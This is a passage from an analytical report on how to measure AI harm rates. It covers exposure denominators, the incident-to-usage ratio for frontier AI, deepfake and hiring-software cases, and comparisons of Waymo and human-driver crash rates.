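For AI, too, exposure should count opportunities for the particular harm under study. An exposure figure for poisonings should include questions about how much paracetamol to give a child, but not conversations about spreadsheets, which can't end with someone taking the wrong dose of a medicine.

The analyst should also measure exposure at a step that comes before the safeguard she wants to evaluate. Suppose people ask a chatbot one million questions about doses, it answers 1,000 of them wrongly, and 100 people are poisoned. After an update, it answers 100 of another million questions wrongly, and ten people are poisoned. Harm per question has fallen by 90%. If she had used wrong answers as the measure of exposure, she would have found one poisoning for every ten wrong answers in both periods and missed the improvement.

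Another choice is whether to count people or time. Epidemiologists divide injuries either by the number of people at risk or by the total time those people spent at risk. A thousand people who each talk to a chatbot for an hour a day have the same exposure as a thousand who each talk to it for an hour a week if the analyst counts people, but seven times as much if she counts hours. Hours are probably the better measure for a harm that builds up with long use, such as emotional dependence.

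### Users, messages, tokens and money

No single measure suits every harm, and the most suitable one is often the hardest to obtain.

| Measure | Good for | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Users | Showing how far a product has spread | Counts heavy and light users equally |
| Conversations or messages | Harm from a chatbot's replies | Most have nothing to do with the harm |
| Tokens | Total computing activity | Changes when models work differently |
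| Spending | Business use, when message counts are secret | Omits free use and depends on prices |
| Automated decisions | Hiring, lending, medical software | Companies rarely publish them |
| People targeted | Scams and other deliberate misuse | Offenders hide their attempts |
| Residents | Burden on the public, including non-users | Barely changes as AI use grows |

User numbers are the easiest to find, but they understate growth in exposure if each person also uses the product more. According to OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* (2026), people sent 50% more messages a day six months after signing up than at first. If a chatbot's users double and each sends 50% more messages, total messages triple. If the risk per message stays the same, harm also triples, and harm per user rises by half.

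*Tokens* are the pieces of text, often parts of words, that a language model processes. Trout and colleagues point out that reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, can use orders of magnitude more tokens for slightly better results. If a company switches to a model that uses ten times as many tokens per answer, harm per token falls by 90% even if every answer is as dangerous as before. Switching to a more efficient model, which answers the same questions with fewer tokens, raises harm per token in the same way. Google's token totals also include tokens used by the AI it runs on every search query.

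Spending is a better guide to business use than to consumer use. Trout and colleagues decided against using AI companies' total revenue because free users bring in nothing and a subscriber pays the same fee however much she uses the product. They instead used what businesses pay to access models through an *API*, a connection that lets one program send requests to another. These payments generally rise with use, but if prices halve while use doubles, spending stays flat and an analyst would miss the growth.

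Counting the organisations that have adopted a technology can also miss growth in its use. To estimate exposure to wrongful arrest, Mengesha and colleagues started from a survey in which 54 of 268 US cities (20%) used face recognition in 2020. They projected that the share of jurisdictions using it rose from 25% in 2023 to 27% in 2024, an increase of 8%. Over the same period, police searches on one commercial system doubled. If wrongful arrests had risen by half that year, the rate per jurisdiction using face recognition would have risen by 39%, while the rate per search would have fallen by 25%.

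### When the victim is not a user

Many victims of AI harm never used the system that harmed them. Suppose a voice-cloning service has 10,000 customers, 100 of them fraudsters who cheat 1,000 people a year. The next year, 90,000 honest customers join, and the same 100 fraudsters automate their calls and cheat 5,000 people. Victims per customer fall from 0.10 to 0.05, even though five times as many people lose money. The number of victims per 100,000 residents would show the increase.

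A population measure of this kind exists for sexual deepfakes. UNICEF, the UN children's agency, worked with the child-protection network ECPAT and Interpol on household surveys in 11 countries. The researchers estimate that at least 1.2 million children had their images turned into sexually explicit deepfakes in the past year, as many as one in 25 children in some of the countries. The surveys covered children aged 12 to 17, whether or not they had used an AI tool. Repeating the surveys with the same questions could show whether a child's risk is falling.

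A population measure can't show why the risk changed, because it combines two things:

victims per resident = attempts per resident × victims per attempt

Harm could fall because offenders made fewer attempts or because people became better at protecting themselves. Telling these apart requires an estimate of how many people the offenders approached. Mengesha and colleagues argue that even a crude estimate would be useful.

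Job applicants don't choose the software that screens them either. Santoro cites an estimate that 99% of Fortune 500 companies use software to track applicants, and points out that this is a poor measure of exposure. An analyst needs the number of hiring decisions that AI influenced, but neither employers nor vendors have to disclose it.

An age discrimination lawsuit by job seekers over 40 against Workday, which sells hiring software, gives a rare indication of the scale. Law and the Workplace's *AI Bias Lawsuit Against Workday Reaches Next Stage* (2025) reports that Workday told the court employers had used its tools to reject 1.1 billion applications during the relevant period. An analyst can't use this number as the exposure figure because it leaves out successful applications and probably includes many that AI never assessed, since Workday argued that employers can choose whether to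 use its AI features (Davis Wright Tremaine, 2025).

Exposure can also be measured by the number of applications or the number of applicants. The *Order Granting Preliminary Collective Certification* from the US District Court for the Northern District of California describes plaintiffs who say they applied for hundreds of jobs through Workday and that employers turned them down almost every time. If the same flaw causes 300 rejections of one person, an analyst could count 300 harmful decisions or one harmed person. The rate per application would be more useful to someone auditing the software, while the rate per job seeker would show whether the harm falls repeatedly on the same people.

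### Three rates from the same hospital

Santoro considers three ways to count exposure to AI in healthcare. The narrowest unit is the *model output*, which is any prediction, risk score or alert, even if no clinician sees it. The next is the *AI-assisted decision*, in which the system makes a recommendation and a clinician responds to it. The broadest is the *patient encounter*, meaning any visit or stay during which an AI system was running in any capacity.

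The table shows a hypothetical hospital where AI contributes to 40 injuries in each of two years. In the second year, the hospital sets its software to recalculate risk scores twice as often but to show doctors fewer recommendations.

| Unit of exposure | Year 1 | Injuries per unit | Year 2 | Injuries per unit | Change in rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model outputs | 4 million | 10 per million | 8 million | 5 per million | Falls by half |
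| AI-assisted decisions | 100,000 | 40 per 100,000 | 80,000 | 50 per 100,000 | Rises by a quarter |
| Patient encounters | 20,000 | 2 per 1,000 | 20,000 | 2 per 1,000 | None |

Although the same number of patients were hurt in both years, out of the same number treated, the software vendor could say that its product had become twice as safe, and a critic could say that it had become more dangerous.

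Santoro argues that each unit implies a different view of who is responsible. A rate per output mainly reflects the model's performance, while a rate per decision also depends on how clinicians respond to it. A rate per encounter covers everything the hospital does with AI, but it counts a stay in which AI guided the main diagnosis the same as one in which AI played a trivial part.

The units also differ in how easily hospitals could count them. A single stay can produce hundreds of outputs, and hospitals can't use current records to trace an injury back to one of them. Encounters are the easiest to estimate. Decisions are harder because most electronic health records don't mark which ones involved AI, though Santoro thinks better logging could fix this. Decisions are probably the best of the three for judging whether AI-assisted care is becoming safer, as long as the hospital also reports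 how often the software makes a recommendation. Otherwise a change in that rate could look like a change in safety.

### How the incident-to-usage ratio works

Trout and colleagues estimate that incidents per unit of use fell by about 80% between 2023 and 2025, which is the boldest claim that AI harm is declining. The estimate covers *frontier AI* (the most advanced general-purpose models) and the products built on it. Nobody has a complete count of incidents or use, so Trout and colleagues built an index of each.

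The incident index combines four series:

- entries in the AI Incident Database (AIID) that involve generative or frontier AI;
- lawsuits over such systems, 173 of which people filed in those three years;
- OpenAI's content moderation, which covers notices it received under an EU law, action it took on its own initiative, and material it reported to the child-abuse hotline run by NCMEC;
- Anthropic's account bans and reports to the same hotline.

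The usage index combines monthly users of Google's Gemini, weekly users of ChatGPT, daily ChatGPT messages, tokens processed across the industry, and business spending on APIs. Spending counts twice, partly to balance the other four series, which mostly reflect consumer use.

Trout and colleagues describe each index as a simple average of its series, after dividing each series by its own 2023 value. By 2025 the incident index had reached 3.77 and the usage index 19.26, so the ratio between them was:

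3.77 / 19.26 = 0.196

The ratio fell by about 80% from its 2023 value of 1. It shows how much faster use grew than recorded incidents, but it does not measure how many people AI harmed in either year.

The company records had to be cleaned before use. In 2024, OpenAI withdrew a feature that let search engines find shared chats and removed the existing links in bulk. Trout and colleagues excluded this step, which made up more than 80% of the action OpenAI took on its own initiative that year. Including it would have made the 2024 figure much higher and the growth to 2025 much smaller, so excluding it worked against their conclusion.

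To test whether the result depended on any particular source, they removed each of the nine series in turn, and then every possible pair. The ratio fell in 44 of these 45 variations. With one series removed, it ended between 11.2% (without ChatGPT users) and 30.9% (without the AIID) of its 2023 value.

Trout and colleagues conclude that the evidence indicates a direction of change but is not definitive. Three yearly figures are too few to establish a statistically significant trend, and several series have no data for 2023. The incident index combines harms that occurred with attempts that companies stopped and allegations that no court has decided, and any index that combines different harms has this problem. Businesses have reasons to hide their AI failures, so most of those failures are missing from the data.

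### The same fall with no improvement in safety

The ratio would also fall if AI stayed just as dangerous but news reports and lawsuits grew more slowly than use. In the table's hypothetical case, harms stay at ten per million uses, while use and reports grow at the rates Trout and colleagues found.

| | 2023 | 2025 | Growth factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uses | 100 million | 1,926 million | 19.26 |
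| Harms per million uses | 10 | 10 | 1.00 |
| Harms | 1,000 | 19,260 | 19.26 |
| Share reported | 20% | 3.9% | 0.196 |
| Reports | 200 | 754 | 3.77 |
| Reports per million uses | 2.0 | 0.39 | 0.196 |

In this example, harm grew nineteenfold, but reports per use still fell by 80%. The share of harm that gets reported has probably fallen somewhat, because AI failures have become less newsworthy and the AIID's editors can process only so many stories. AIID entries on frontier AI roughly doubled over the period, while business spending on APIs grew 25-fold. Nobody has measured the share reported, so we don't know whether it fell as far as in the example.

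Abraham and colleagues found a similar pattern when they divided driverless-car incidents in the AIID by miles driven. The number of incidents stayed flat while mileage grew, so the rate fell, though not by a statistically significant amount. They took this to mean that the incidents were due to more driving rather than worsening safety. But a database with a fixed capacity for recording incidents would also give a flat count, whatever happened on the roads.

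Removing one series at a time can't reveal a bias that the remaining series share. Suppose harm and use both grow 19.26-fold, but three sources record only 3-, 4- and 5-fold growth in harm because each captures a shrinking share of the cases. Harm per unit of use will then appear to fall whichever source is removed, even though it hasn't changed.

| Sources kept | Average growth in reports | Ratio to growth in use |
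|---|---|---|
| All three | 4.0 | 21% |
| Without the first | 4.5 | 23% |
| Without the second | 4.0 | 21% |
| Without the third | 3.5 | 18% |

All 44 versions show a fall of more than 75%, although the harm rate never changed. The test shows that no single source is responsible for the result, but the declines are not independent confirmations, because they all come from combinations of the same nine series.

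The ratio rose in only one variation, which excluded both the AIID and the lawsuits. That left only company records in the incident index, which jumped to 145.8. Trout and colleagues attribute this to missing data, which is reasonable, since OpenAI's records for 2023 are partial and Anthropic's give no baseline for measuring growth. The jump also suggests that gaps in the data greatly affect the method's results. If two of the four series really averaged 145.8, the average of all four would be at least 73, not 3.77. The tests therefore can't show whether the ratio would still fall without news reports and lawsuits.

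A comparison within one company avoids some of these problems, because both sets of figures concern the same company's products and neither depends on what journalists choose to cover. Between 2024 and 2025, OpenAI's content-moderation series grew by a factor of 5.1 and daily ChatGPT messages by a factor of 5.8, so moderation per message fell by only 12.5%, while the main ratio fell by an average of about 56% a year. However, some of the moderation figures cover only the EU, while the message counts are worldwide.

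Moderation figures also rise when a company gets better at finding abuse, and Trout and colleagues think this may have hidden a larger improvement. For harm per message to have fallen by 56%, OpenAI would have had to catch about twice as large a share of violations in 2025 as in 2024. That is possible, so the comparison doesn't refute the claim of an 80% decline. But it is the only comparison that doesn't rely on news reports and lawsuits, and it gives the claim much weaker support. Reports clearly grew more slowly than use, but we can't tell from the data how much of the difference came from safer AI.

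### When low-risk use grows fastest

Even if every harm were reported, the overall rate could fall because people began using AI for safer tasks. In the hypothetical example below, a chatbot answers questions about medicines and helps people write emails, and the risk of each kind of use stays the same.

| | Year 1 conversations | Year 1 harms | Year 2 conversations | Year 2 harms | Harms per million, both years |
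|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medicines | 10 million | 200 | 12 million | 240 | 20 |
| Emails | 10 million | 10 | 108 million | 108 | 1 |
| Total | 20 million | 210 | 120 million | 348 | 10.5, then 2.9 |

The overall rate falls by 72%, even though people who ask about medicines are no safer and the total number of harms rises by two-thirds. The rate would still fall by 68% if the risk of asking about medicines rose from 20 to 25 per million.

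Epidemiologists deal with this by *standardising* rates, which means calculating what the overall rate would have been if the mix had not changed. The analyst applies the second year's rates to the first year's conversations. In the version where medicines became riskier, this gives:

(10 million × 25 per million + 10 million × 1 per million) / 20 million = 13 per million

The standardised rate rises from 10.5 to 13, which is correct because the product became more dangerous. Trout and colleagues can't make this adjustment because neither of their indices separates use by type. Business spending on APIs grew faster than AIID entries or lawsuits, and using AI to sort invoices creates few chances for the kinds of harm described in news stories about chatbots.

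A change in what people use AI for can also hide an improvement. PPC Land's *ChatGPT usage reaches 700 million users as personal applications dominate platform growth* describes research in which non-work messages rose from 53% to more than 70% of consumer messages between June 2024 and June 2025. If more of these conversations concerned health or personal crises, the overall harm rate could have risen even as ChatGPT handled each topic more safely.

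Who uses the product also matters. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption broadened in early 2026* (2026) describes growth across age groups and beyond early adopters. Newcomers may be more likely than experienced users to trust a wrong answer. *Some implications of an event-based definition of exposure*, a paper on road accidents, argues that people learn from repeated encounters with a hazard, so the risk of each encounter normally falls as exposure grows. If AI users learn the same way, a product's harm rate could fall as its users gain experience and rise when many new users join.

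Santoro wants hospitals to report exposure separately by race, gender, insurance status and type of care, because an overall rate can hide harm to one group. This breakdown would also let an analyst standardise the rate, but it requires more data, because a group's rate is unreliable when it is based on too few injuries.

### Estimating deepfake exposure from GitHub stars

Anyone can download deepfake software and run it privately, so no company or agency knows how many deepfakes people make. Abraham and colleagues measured the software's popularity instead. They counted the stars for eight leading deepfake projects, including DeepFaceLab and Roop, on GitHub, a website where programmers share code. Users star a project to bookmark it or show approval.

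Old software falls out of use, so they gave the stars a half-life of 24 months, which means a thousand stars count as 500 after two years. They scaled the result to run from 10 to 100 and used it with Google searches for "deepfake" to estimate how many incidents to expect each month. Months with more incidents than expected had a high adjusted risk.

After this adjustment for exposure, the risk fell in 2025 even though incidents rose. In Abraham and colleagues' more detailed analysis, incidents averaged 6.7 a month from January 2023 to January 2025, and the adjusted risk was 0.69 standard deviations above its long-run average. From February to September 2025, incidents rose to 13.2 a month, the highest level in the data, but the adjusted risk fell almost to its average. They say they don't know whether the risk really returned to normal or the measure of exposure grew faster than the count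 of incidents.

There are good reasons to doubt that use returned to normal. GitHub stars show interest among programmers, but many people who make abusive images may use a website or app and never visit GitHub. A star also doesn't show whether someone made one deepfake or thousands. And the scaling limits the highest month to ten times the lowest, however much use grew.

The researchers found a lasting rise in risk in 2022 whether they used a half-life of 6, 12 or 24 months, but that consistency can't show whether stars track the number of deepfakes. A survey that asked people how often they had made or received deepfakes could check this directly.

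### What companies now publish about use

OpenAI now publishes more about how people use ChatGPT than it did in 2023, when Trout and colleagues' series began. In February 2026 it launched a public data project called Signals. As of its October update, OpenAI's *Signals individual data* (2026) covers a sample of messages from July 2024 to September 2026. It gives the share of messages on broad topics such as writing and technical help, the share related to work, and whether people are asking for information, having ChatGPT do a task, or expressing themselves. Researchers can download the data under an open licence from *OpenAI Signals v3.0* (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026).

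OpenAI's *From asking to doing* (2026) introduced a country-by-country account of how people use ChatGPT, and Signals ranks countries by messages per person. A rank can't measure exposure, because a country could stay in 20th place while its use tripled if use in other countries tripled too.

Shares of messages are more useful, but only with a figure for growth in total messages, because a topic's share can fall while the number of messages about it rises. OpenAI also publishes growth in weekly users for each region since July 2023. Growth figures are enough to calculate how a harm rate has changed, but a calculation based on user growth would have to account for the number of messages each person sends.

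The published topics are also too broad to measure exposure to most harms. "Practical guidance" could include both a recipe and a question about mixing medicines. OpenAI's software can sort messages much more finely, and the company's study of how users' habits develop used 53 categories. A monthly count of conversations about medicine doses would be far more useful for tracking poisonings than a count of all messages.

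Privacy rules limit what Signals can show. OpenAI (2026) says it adds random noise to the statistics, withholds figures for small groups, and leaves out people who opted out of training on their chats. It also excludes business accounts and its coding agent, Codex, so the data can't provide a total for AI use at work. It leaves out users who give their age as under 18 too, although most of the widely reported suicides in which people blame a chatbot involve teenagers.

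## Driverless cars, where crashes and miles are both recorded

Driverless taxis are the best-measured source of AI harm. Their crashes happen in public, American companies have to report them, the largest operator publishes its mileage, and police records show how often people crash on the same roads. But comparing the cars with human drivers still takes a lot of work, and the same reports can make the cars look much safer or much more dangerous than human drivers. Telling whether the cars are improving is even harder.

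### Which crashes companies have to report

In 2021, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road-safety regulator, issued its Standing General Order. The order requires companies to report crashes of vehicles with anything beyond the most basic driving automation, if the automation was on within 30 seconds of the crash. Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026), in *Rise of the machines*, explain that NHTSA mainly wanted to find defects and order recalls. The reports were therefore not meant for calculating crash rates.

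At first, companies had to report almost any contact, including a car scraping its underside as it turned into a parking lot. An amendment that took effect on 16 June 2025 raised the threshold. According to Waymo (2025), the largest driverless taxi company, operators now have to report a crash without injuries if it causes more than $1,000 of damage, if it involves only one vehicle, or if their own vehicle hit something. A company no longer has to report a crash in which a human driver bumps a stopped robotaxi and does $500 of damage, but it still has to report one in which the robotaxi bumps the other car.

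Waymo stopped comparing its property-damage crashes with those of human drivers because no police force records human crashes under such a lopsided rule. Companies must still report every crash with an injury or a deployed airbag, so those counts should be comparable before and after the amendment.

The order doesn't require companies to report their mileage. Waymo publishes its driverless mileage voluntarily, while other companies release little or nothing. Teoh and his co-authors could therefore count crashes for Cruise, Waymo's former competitor, but could not calculate Cruise's crash rate.

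### From 1,692 reports to 64 crashes

Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger did their study for the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by car insurers. They started with every report from July 2021 to December 2024 on Level 4 vehicles, which can drive themselves without supervision under certain conditions.

| What the researchers kept | Number left |
|---|---|
| All reports | 1,692 |
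| One report per incident | 977 |
| Real crashes on public roads with the automation driving | 736 |
| Crashes that a person would or might have reported to the police | 159 |
| Those involving Waymo | 89 |
| Those in which the Waymo had no human driver | 64 |

Many of the duplicates arose because two companies had to report the same crash. General Motors, for example, filed a second report for each incident at Cruise, which it owned.

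Deciding which crashes a human driver would have reported was the hardest step. Drivers usually have to tell the police about a crash only if it injures someone or does more than about $1,000 of damage, and many don't report even those. NHTSA research suggests that more than half of all crashes and about a third of injury crashes go unreported. Comparing everything a robotaxi company reports with what the police record would therefore make robotaxis look worse relative to human drivers than they are.

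The researchers read each crash description and, ignoring the car's expensive sensors and the company name on its side, judged whether a reasonable person would have reported the crash. A deployed airbag counted as a yes. If someone complained of pain but left the scene, the researchers took that as a sign that nobody would have called the police. At least two of the three researchers had to agree, and they discussed the cases where no two did. They classed 80 of the 736 crashes as yes, 79 as maybe and 577 as no, so 22% were either yes or maybe.

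Waymo's 64 crashes took place over about 50 million driverless miles, a rate of 1.28 per million. Human drivers in the same areas had 4.06 per million, so Waymo's rate was 68% lower, with a 95% confidence interval of 60% to 75%. Both figures exclude freeways, where Waymo did not yet operate without a driver.

The study's own counts show how much this result depends on the threshold.

| Driverless Waymo crashes counted | Crashes | Per million miles | Compared with human drivers |
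|---|---|---|---|
| All that the company reported | 372 | 7.4 | 83% more |
| Yes and maybe | 64 | 1.28 | 68% fewer |
| Yes only | 25 | 0.50 | 88% fewer |

The first row is misleading because it includes scrapes that human drivers rarely report. Of the other two rows, Teoh and colleagues chose the one less favourable to Waymo.

They also checked their judgements against signs of police involvement in the reports, which appeared in 68% of the yes cases, 42% of the maybes and 16% of the noes. They conclude that their method may overstate how many crashes reach the police. But there are so many noes that 16% of them is 92 crashes, and the three groups together include about 180 crashes with police involvement, more than the 159 they classed as reportable. Applying these percentages to Waymo's driverless crashes gives about 83 with police involvement, or 59% fewer per mile than human drivers.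 Police may attend a robotaxi's minor crash more readily than a human driver's, so this figure probably understates Waymo's advantage, but it suggests the study's estimate is less cautious than it seems.

### Why the cities differ

| Area | Waymo crashes | Waymo, per million miles | Human drivers, per million miles | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 31 | 1.10 | 4.63 | 76% fewer |
| San Francisco | 25 | 1.56 | 2.40 | 35% fewer |
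| Los Angeles | 6 | 1.16 | 4.01 | 71% fewer |
| Austin | 2 | 3.60 | 3.48 | 3% more |

The Austin figure is based on only two crashes, so it is almost no evidence of how safe the cars were there. The San Francisco comparison is uneven because Waymo drove mostly within the city, while the human figures cover a much larger urban area that includes Oakland.

Estimates of human mileage are also uncertain. The official estimate for the San Francisco area rose from 8.2 billion miles in 2023 to 10.5 billion in 2024, although the number of crashes barely changed. Teoh and colleagues suspect a data error or a change in how states report mileage. If human mileage had stayed at its 2023 level, Waymo's crash rate in San Francisco in 2024 would have been 46% below that of human drivers instead of 31%. The estimate for Phoenix moved in the opposite direction, and the researchers found that these changes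 made little difference to the overall result.

Waymo had 81% fewer injury crashes per mile than human drivers, but part of this advantage comes from cars with nobody inside. The Waymo was empty in 31 of the 64 crashes. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (Jang, 2026), a study of automated driving systems (ADS) from several companies, found that 28% of driverless vehicles' crashes injured someone, compared with 66% for human-driven vehicles. For driverless vehicles with passengers, the share was 44%, so empty vehicles accounted for about 42% of the gap. Having fewer people in cars reduces injuries, but it doesn't show that the software drives better.

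### How Waymo compares itself with people

Waymo's own analysis covers far more driving, the 271.3 million miles its cars had travelled without a human driver by June 2026. Waymo calculates that the cars had 82% fewer injury crashes than human drivers would have had over the same distance (0.67 per million miles, compared with 3.77).

The human rate, or *benchmark*, starts with police-reported injury crashes and mileage for passenger vehicles in the counties where Waymo operates, excluding freeways. Waymo assumes that 32% of human injury crashes go unreported, so it divides the police figure by 0.68. It also gives more weight to the neighbourhoods where its taxis drive most, using map squares of about half a square mile. Dense districts have more crashes, so this adjustment raised the injury benchmark by 29% when Waymo introduced it in 2024.

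Both adjustments are reasonable, but they favour Waymo. Without the correction for unreported crashes, the 82% reduction becomes 74%. If the neighbourhood weighting still raises the benchmark by 29%, removing it as well would lower the reduction to about 66%, which would still be a large advantage over human drivers.

The benchmark also counts every vehicle in a crash, so a collision between two human drivers counts twice. This is the right comparison, because Waymo counts each of its own vehicles that crashes. An American crash involves 1.8 vehicles on average, so dividing the number of human crashes by human mileage would make Waymo look almost twice as bad as it should.

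To account for under-reporting, IIHS removed minor crashes from Waymo's record, whereas Waymo adds unreported crashes to the human record. The two methods give nearly the same reduction in injury crashes, 81% and 82%. This is good evidence that neither method badly distorts the result, but both analyses use Waymo's mileage and crash reports, so comparing them can't reveal errors in those reports.

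The agreement is weaker in San Francisco. Waymo's benchmarks for Phoenix and Los Angeles are about one and a half times the human injury rates in the IIHS study, as expected from the correction for unreported crashes. For San Francisco, Waymo's benchmark is 6.71 per million miles, more than five times the IIHS rate of 1.27. Most of the gap is probably because Waymo's benchmark reflects driving on crowded city streets rather than across the whole urban area. Waymo reports 90% fewer injury crashes in San Francisco, while the IIHS figures give 76% fewer.

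Insurance claims provide a partly separate check because they come from people seeking compensation. A study by Waymo and the reinsurer Swiss Re covered 25 million miles and found 92% fewer bodily injury claims than human drivers had. Liability claims depend on who was at fault, so this figure is not a crash rate.

Some safety advocates call the crash data incomplete (Hawkins, 2026, *Waymo hits 170 million miles while avoiding serious mayhem*). The federal order covers only crashes, so companies need not report a robotaxi that delays an ambulance without hitting anything. Analysts are concerned that Waymo's cars drive only on urban roads the company has mapped in advance (Quartz, 2026). The results therefore may not hold on rural roads or in snow. Waymo also says it hasn't driven enough miles to compare deaths.

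Another objection is that the human benchmark includes people who are drunk, tired or looking at their phones. A comparison with sober, attentive drivers would be more demanding, but nobody records how many miles such people drive. The average driver is still the right comparison for estimating how many crashes robotaxis prevent by replacing ordinary driving.

Robotaxis can also add traffic. At Waymo's published crash rates, injury crashes would increase overall only if its cars drove more than 5.6 miles for every human-driven mile they replaced. Rides that replace human driving are unlikely to reach that ratio, even with many empty trips between them. But a ride that replaces a walk or a train journey removes no human driving, so its crash risk adds to the total.

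### Safer than people, or getting safer?

A fleet could have 82% fewer injury crashes than human drivers every year without ever improving. Seeing a trend requires comparing Waymo's crash rates in different periods. Its website gives running totals, so the figures for a single period come from subtracting an earlier release from a later one.

Waymo's release through June 2026 gives 841 fewer injury crashes than the human benchmark, a reduction of 82.12%. That implies about 1,024 crashes for human drivers and 183 for Waymo. The same calculation with the release through December 2025 gives 122 for Waymo. The December total excludes Atlanta, which Waymo (2026) added to its analysis in the release through March 2026. Removing Atlanta's seven injury crashes and 8.6 million miles from the June figures leaves the same four areas in both periods.

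| Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles and Austin | Up to December 2025 | January to June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Driverless miles | 170.7 million | 92.0 million |
| Injury crashes | 122 | 54 |
| Injury crashes per million miles | 0.71 | 0.59 |
| Human benchmark per million miles | 3.9 | 3.3 |
| Reduction compared with benchmark | 82% | 82% |
| Crashes with an airbag deployment | 48 | 30 |
| Airbag crashes per million miles | 0.28 | 0.33 |

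Waymo's first 122 injury crashes happened over more than five years, and the next 54 happened in six months because its cars were driving many more miles. Injury crashes per mile fell by 18%, but the benchmark for human drivers also fell by about 16%, mainly because of a drop in the San Francisco area. If Waymo calculated the benchmark in the same way for both releases, its cars were doing more of their driving on streets where people also crash less, which would explain nearly all of the fall in its crash rate.

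The rate of crashes with an airbag deployment rose by 16%. Airbag deployments are a useful check because counting them doesn't depend on whether someone mentions an injury. Both changes are small enough to be due to chance, so these figures don't show whether Waymo's cars became safer or more dangerous in 2026.

The results for serious injuries seem more encouraging. Waymo's stated reduction in crashes with a serious injury or death rose from 92% to 95% between the two releases. The count was three in both, so the percentage rose because Waymo added miles without recording any more serious crashes. That may be a real success, since the benchmark predicted about 20 more. However, Waymo relies on police reports to confirm these cases and marks a case as "unknown" if it can't get the report in time, so some serious crashes from early 2026 may be missing.

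Rounding can also hide a trend. *Waymo achieves 94% fewer serious-injury crashes than humans over 220 million miles* (Alvarez, 2026) reports 707 fewer injury crashes, or 82% fewer, for the release to March 2026. Because the percentage is rounded to a whole number, Waymo's total number of injury crashes could be anywhere from 150 to 160, a range too wide to show whether the rate rose or fell between the first and second quarters. Researchers can get more precise counts from Waymo's downloadable files, which list each crash by month, but they still have to work out the miles for each period by comparing releases.

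In the IIHS study's earlier comparison, Waymo had 16 police-reportable driverless crashes in 2023 and 47 in 2024, while its mileage more than quadrupled. The crash rate fell by about a third, from 1.75 to 1.18 per million miles, with declines in both Phoenix and San Francisco. The drop is encouraging, but with only 16 crashes in the first year, it could be due to chance. Teoh and colleagues say only that Waymo has maintained its level of safety while expanding.

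### A 42% fall that spans a rule change

Mengesha and colleagues found a larger improvement for the whole industry. They divided the incidents in NHTSA's records, 537 in 2024 and 1,021 in 2025, by an estimated 57 million and 187 million miles. The rate fell 42%, from 9.4 to 5.4 incidents per million miles. They estimated a 91% probability that the harm was "mitigating", meaning that use was growing while harm per use fell.

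Most of these incidents involved only property damage, and NHTSA raised the reporting threshold for such crashes halfway through 2025, so some of the fall must come from the new rule. Estimating how much requires knowing how many miles were driven after the change. Waymo had driven about 50 million driverless miles by the end of 2024, 96 million by June 2025 (according to EVMagz), and 170.7 million by December. About 62% of its 2025 mileage therefore came in the second half of the year.

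If the same was true of the whole industry, and cars crashed exactly as often in 2025 as in 2024, companies would have reported about 1,760 incidents in 2025 under the old rules, about 740 more than they did. About 1,090 of them would have happened in the second half of the year. To explain the whole fall, the rule change would have had to remove 740 of those 1,090, or about two-thirds.

That is possible, since 78% of the crashes in the IIHS study were too minor for a reasonable person to report, and the automated vehicle struck the other in only 9%. Many of the old reports therefore described the kind of minor bump that companies can now leave out. But the sensors on these cars are expensive, so even a light bump can cause more than $1,000 of damage.

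Unless serious crashes also became much rarer, the rule change probably removed far fewer than two-thirds of reports. In Jang's counts, crashes with a deployed airbag or at least a minor injury made up 12% of incidents from 2021 to 2024 and 13% from January 2025 to August 2026. If the change had removed two-thirds of reports, all of them minor, that share should have about tripled.

In 43% of the collisions that Waymo had reported by the end of 2025, both vehicles' speeds changed by less than one mile per hour. Even if the amendment removed only 40% of reports, the 2025 rate under the old rules would have been about 7.3 per million miles, and the fall would be 23% instead of 42%.

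The mileage is uncertain too. Mengesha and colleagues estimated the industry's total miles from Waymo's, using the average of two figures for Waymo's share, 49% and 68%. The 68% is Waymo's share of crash reports, which matches its share of miles only if its cars crash as often as everyone else's. The rate in 2025 would be about 4.4 per million miles using 49% and about 7.5 using 68%. Correcting the second figure for a 40% loss of reports would raise it to 9.9, slightly higher than in 2024.

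The 91% probability doesn't account for the change in the reporting rule. Mengesha and colleagues allowed for only about 10% error in the incident counts, which is too little to cover it. Driverless cars may have become safer in 2025, but this calculation can't show whether they did or by how much. Counting only injury crashes would avoid the effect of the rule change, but the industry's mileage would still be missing.

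### Comparing crashes when nobody publishes the miles

For companies that don't publish mileage, researchers can use a method called *quasi-induced exposure*, which estimates exposure from the crashes themselves. In a rear-end crash, one vehicle strikes and the other is struck. The method assumes that the struck vehicle simply happened to be in the way, so a fleet that drives twice as far will be struck about twice as often. The number of times a fleet is struck can then stand in for its mileage:

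striking ratio = rear-end crashes in which the fleet strikes / rear-end crashes in which the fleet is struck

When two human drivers collide, one vehicle strikes and the other is struck, so the ratio of striking to struck vehicles for human drivers is 1. A ratio below 1 suggests that a fleet runs into other vehicles less often than human drivers do for the amount it drives.

Jang applied this to crashes of driverless vehicles from 2021 to 2024 that involved an injury, a tow or a deployed airbag. The ratio was 0.121 (95% confidence interval 0.05 to 0.23), meaning that driverless vehicles ran into another vehicle about once for every eight times that someone ran into them. Without the largest operator, the ratio was 0.143, but so few crashes remained that the interval runs from 0 to 0.45.

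The assumption fails if the way a car drives affects how often others hit it. Suppose a robotaxi brakes so abruptly that other drivers hit it twice as often per mile as they hit an ordinary car. Its ratio would be half what it should be, so the abrupt braking would make it look safer.

Waymo publishes its miles, which makes it possible to test the assumption that other drivers hit driverless cars as often as human-driven ones. In the two-vehicle rear-end crashes that IIHS counted, Waymo's driverless cars struck another vehicle twice and were struck 13 times. That ratio of 0.15 suggests that they hit the vehicle ahead 85% less often than people do. Dividing crashes by miles instead gives a reduction of 91%, because other drivers hit Waymo's cars 40% less often per mile than they hit human-driven ones. The ratio therefore slightly understated Waymo's advantage, though with 13 crashes the 40%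 difference could be chance.

The striking ratio does little to show whether total harm is falling. If a fleet halves both the crashes in which it strikes another vehicle and those in which it is struck, the ratio stays the same. The ratio also leaves out single-vehicle crashes and crashes involving pedestrians.

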